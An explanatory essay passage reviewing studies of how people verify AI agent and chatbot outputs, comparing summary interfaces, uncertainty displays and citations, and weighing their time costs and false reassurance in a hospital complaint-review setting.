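*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three small studies of how people check an AI agent that looks things up on the web. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the agent didn't ask which to use. Of the people who noticed, one wanted the average price, another the highest price and a third the weekend price.

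The researchers then had 12 employees of a technology company test three ways of summarising the agent's work. These were a flowchart of its steps, a text with citations, and a checklist of requirements followed by the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Right outputs judged correctly | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 92% | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 83% | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
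| Checklist and assumptions | 100% | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist appears to pass the test easily, but each summary had its own three tasks, and the checklist's may have been easier. When people wrongly accepted an output, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors.

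The researchers next built a fuller interface around the checklist and compared it with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. Twelve new participants used both, this time with the tasks balanced between the two interfaces. They judged 77% of outputs correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary record. This was not a clear improvement, but the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

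An interface can also show the AI's two most likely answers instead of one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The paper treats the difference between these gains as a sign of over-reliance. But people didn't do measurably worse on the questions the AI got wrong, so the second answer may still have been worth showing.

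The hospital could do the same with categories by showing two figures beside the bar for delay, one for letters mainly about delay and one for all letters that mention it. It could also show three versions of the map side by side, each made with different settings. If the parking complaints stay together in all three, the manager has more reason to treat them as a group. If they scatter, the settings probably produced the patch.

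Such displays are still mostly proposals. In 2019 Dragicevic, Jansen and colleagues described research papers that let readers switch between alternative analyses and watch the results change. They gave five examples but didn't test whether readers drew better conclusions. Also, if a single AI misread the letters before any map was drawn, all three alternative maps will contain the same mistake, and their agreement could make it more convincing. Having a patients' group draw up a second set of categories would be a better check, much as counter-mapping sets a rival author's map against the official one.

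Researchers have tested animated displays of uncertainty, but not on AI review. These displays show one possible outcome after another in place of an error bar. Suppose an estimated 60% of complaints on one ward and 63% on another are about delay. The bars change with every frame, and if the second ward is ahead in only 65 of 100 frames, viewers can see that the ranking is uncertain. In a 2015 experiment, Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar found that animations like this helped people judge how reliably one quantity exceeds another, compared with error bars. The usual version shows only statistical uncertainty. To show doubt about what counts as a complaint about delay, the hospital would have to change the counting rule between frames as well.

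Designers can also make a chart look provisional by drawing it as if by hand. In 2012 Jo Wood and colleagues built and tested software that does this. People felt more positive about adding comments to a chart that was clearly sketchy, which could be useful in a review, but the wobbly outlines made areas harder to compare. Nobody in the study had to reject a wrong chart, so the style may make people more willing to criticise without helping them find errors. Srivastava and colleagues' fuzzy map circles lowered trust, but the task had no wrong maps, so it didn't test whether the circles help people catch errors either.

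Drucker's graphics go furthest in presenting a chart as an interpretation, because they build a point of view into the axes. Her essay proposes them but doesn't test them on readers. A trial could give one group an ordinary timeline of the complaints and another group one that stretches where patients felt the wait most, then ask both groups to find conclusions the letters don't support. The stretched version might remind people that someone chose the scale, or it might just be harder to read.

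### What the safeguards cost

Most useful checks take time. At the speeds that Irons and colleagues measured, checking 400 answers would take about five hours with full articles and under three with AI explanations. In the study of links, people spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked on a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Implicit answers took people significantly longer to use than plain advice. If a hospital adds such a step without giving its reviewers more time, they may rush or skip it.

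Safeguards can also be annoying. The NASA researchers found PaperTrail significantly less usable than ordinary citations, and one called it cluttered on a small laptop screen. Bo and colleagues found that highlighting uncertain words gave people a worse opinion of the advice but affected their reliance on it less than the other two designs did. Reviewers who dislike a display may work around it, so a hospital should check whether they still use it after a few months.

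Warier reviewers also reject more correct outputs. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 outputs to check, 100 of them wrong, and gives its reviewers three passages instead of the full documents. At the rates from the news articles, they would catch 7 more errors but reject about 60 more correct outputs. Leaving aside the time saved, this is worth doing only if a missed error does more harm than eight or nine needless rejections. That might be true for allegations of abuse, but probably not for complaints about parking.

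The hardest drawback to notice is that a safeguard can reassure people without protecting them. In the final study of web agents, the new interface put a green tick on each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the agent was wrong. When people accepted a wrong output, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary record. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the difference. Similarly, one person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

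Even links, which reduced over-reliance the most, raised people's confidence when Theta was wrong. People who saw links with its answer rated their confidence in their own final answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who saw a bare answer, although more than two-thirds of the final answers given with links were wrong.

A hospital could test whether its own links work this way by replacing some of them with links to unrelated letters. Reviewers who use the links should then reject the affected figures or report the fault. If reviewers approve as many figures as before, the links are not helping them check the figures.
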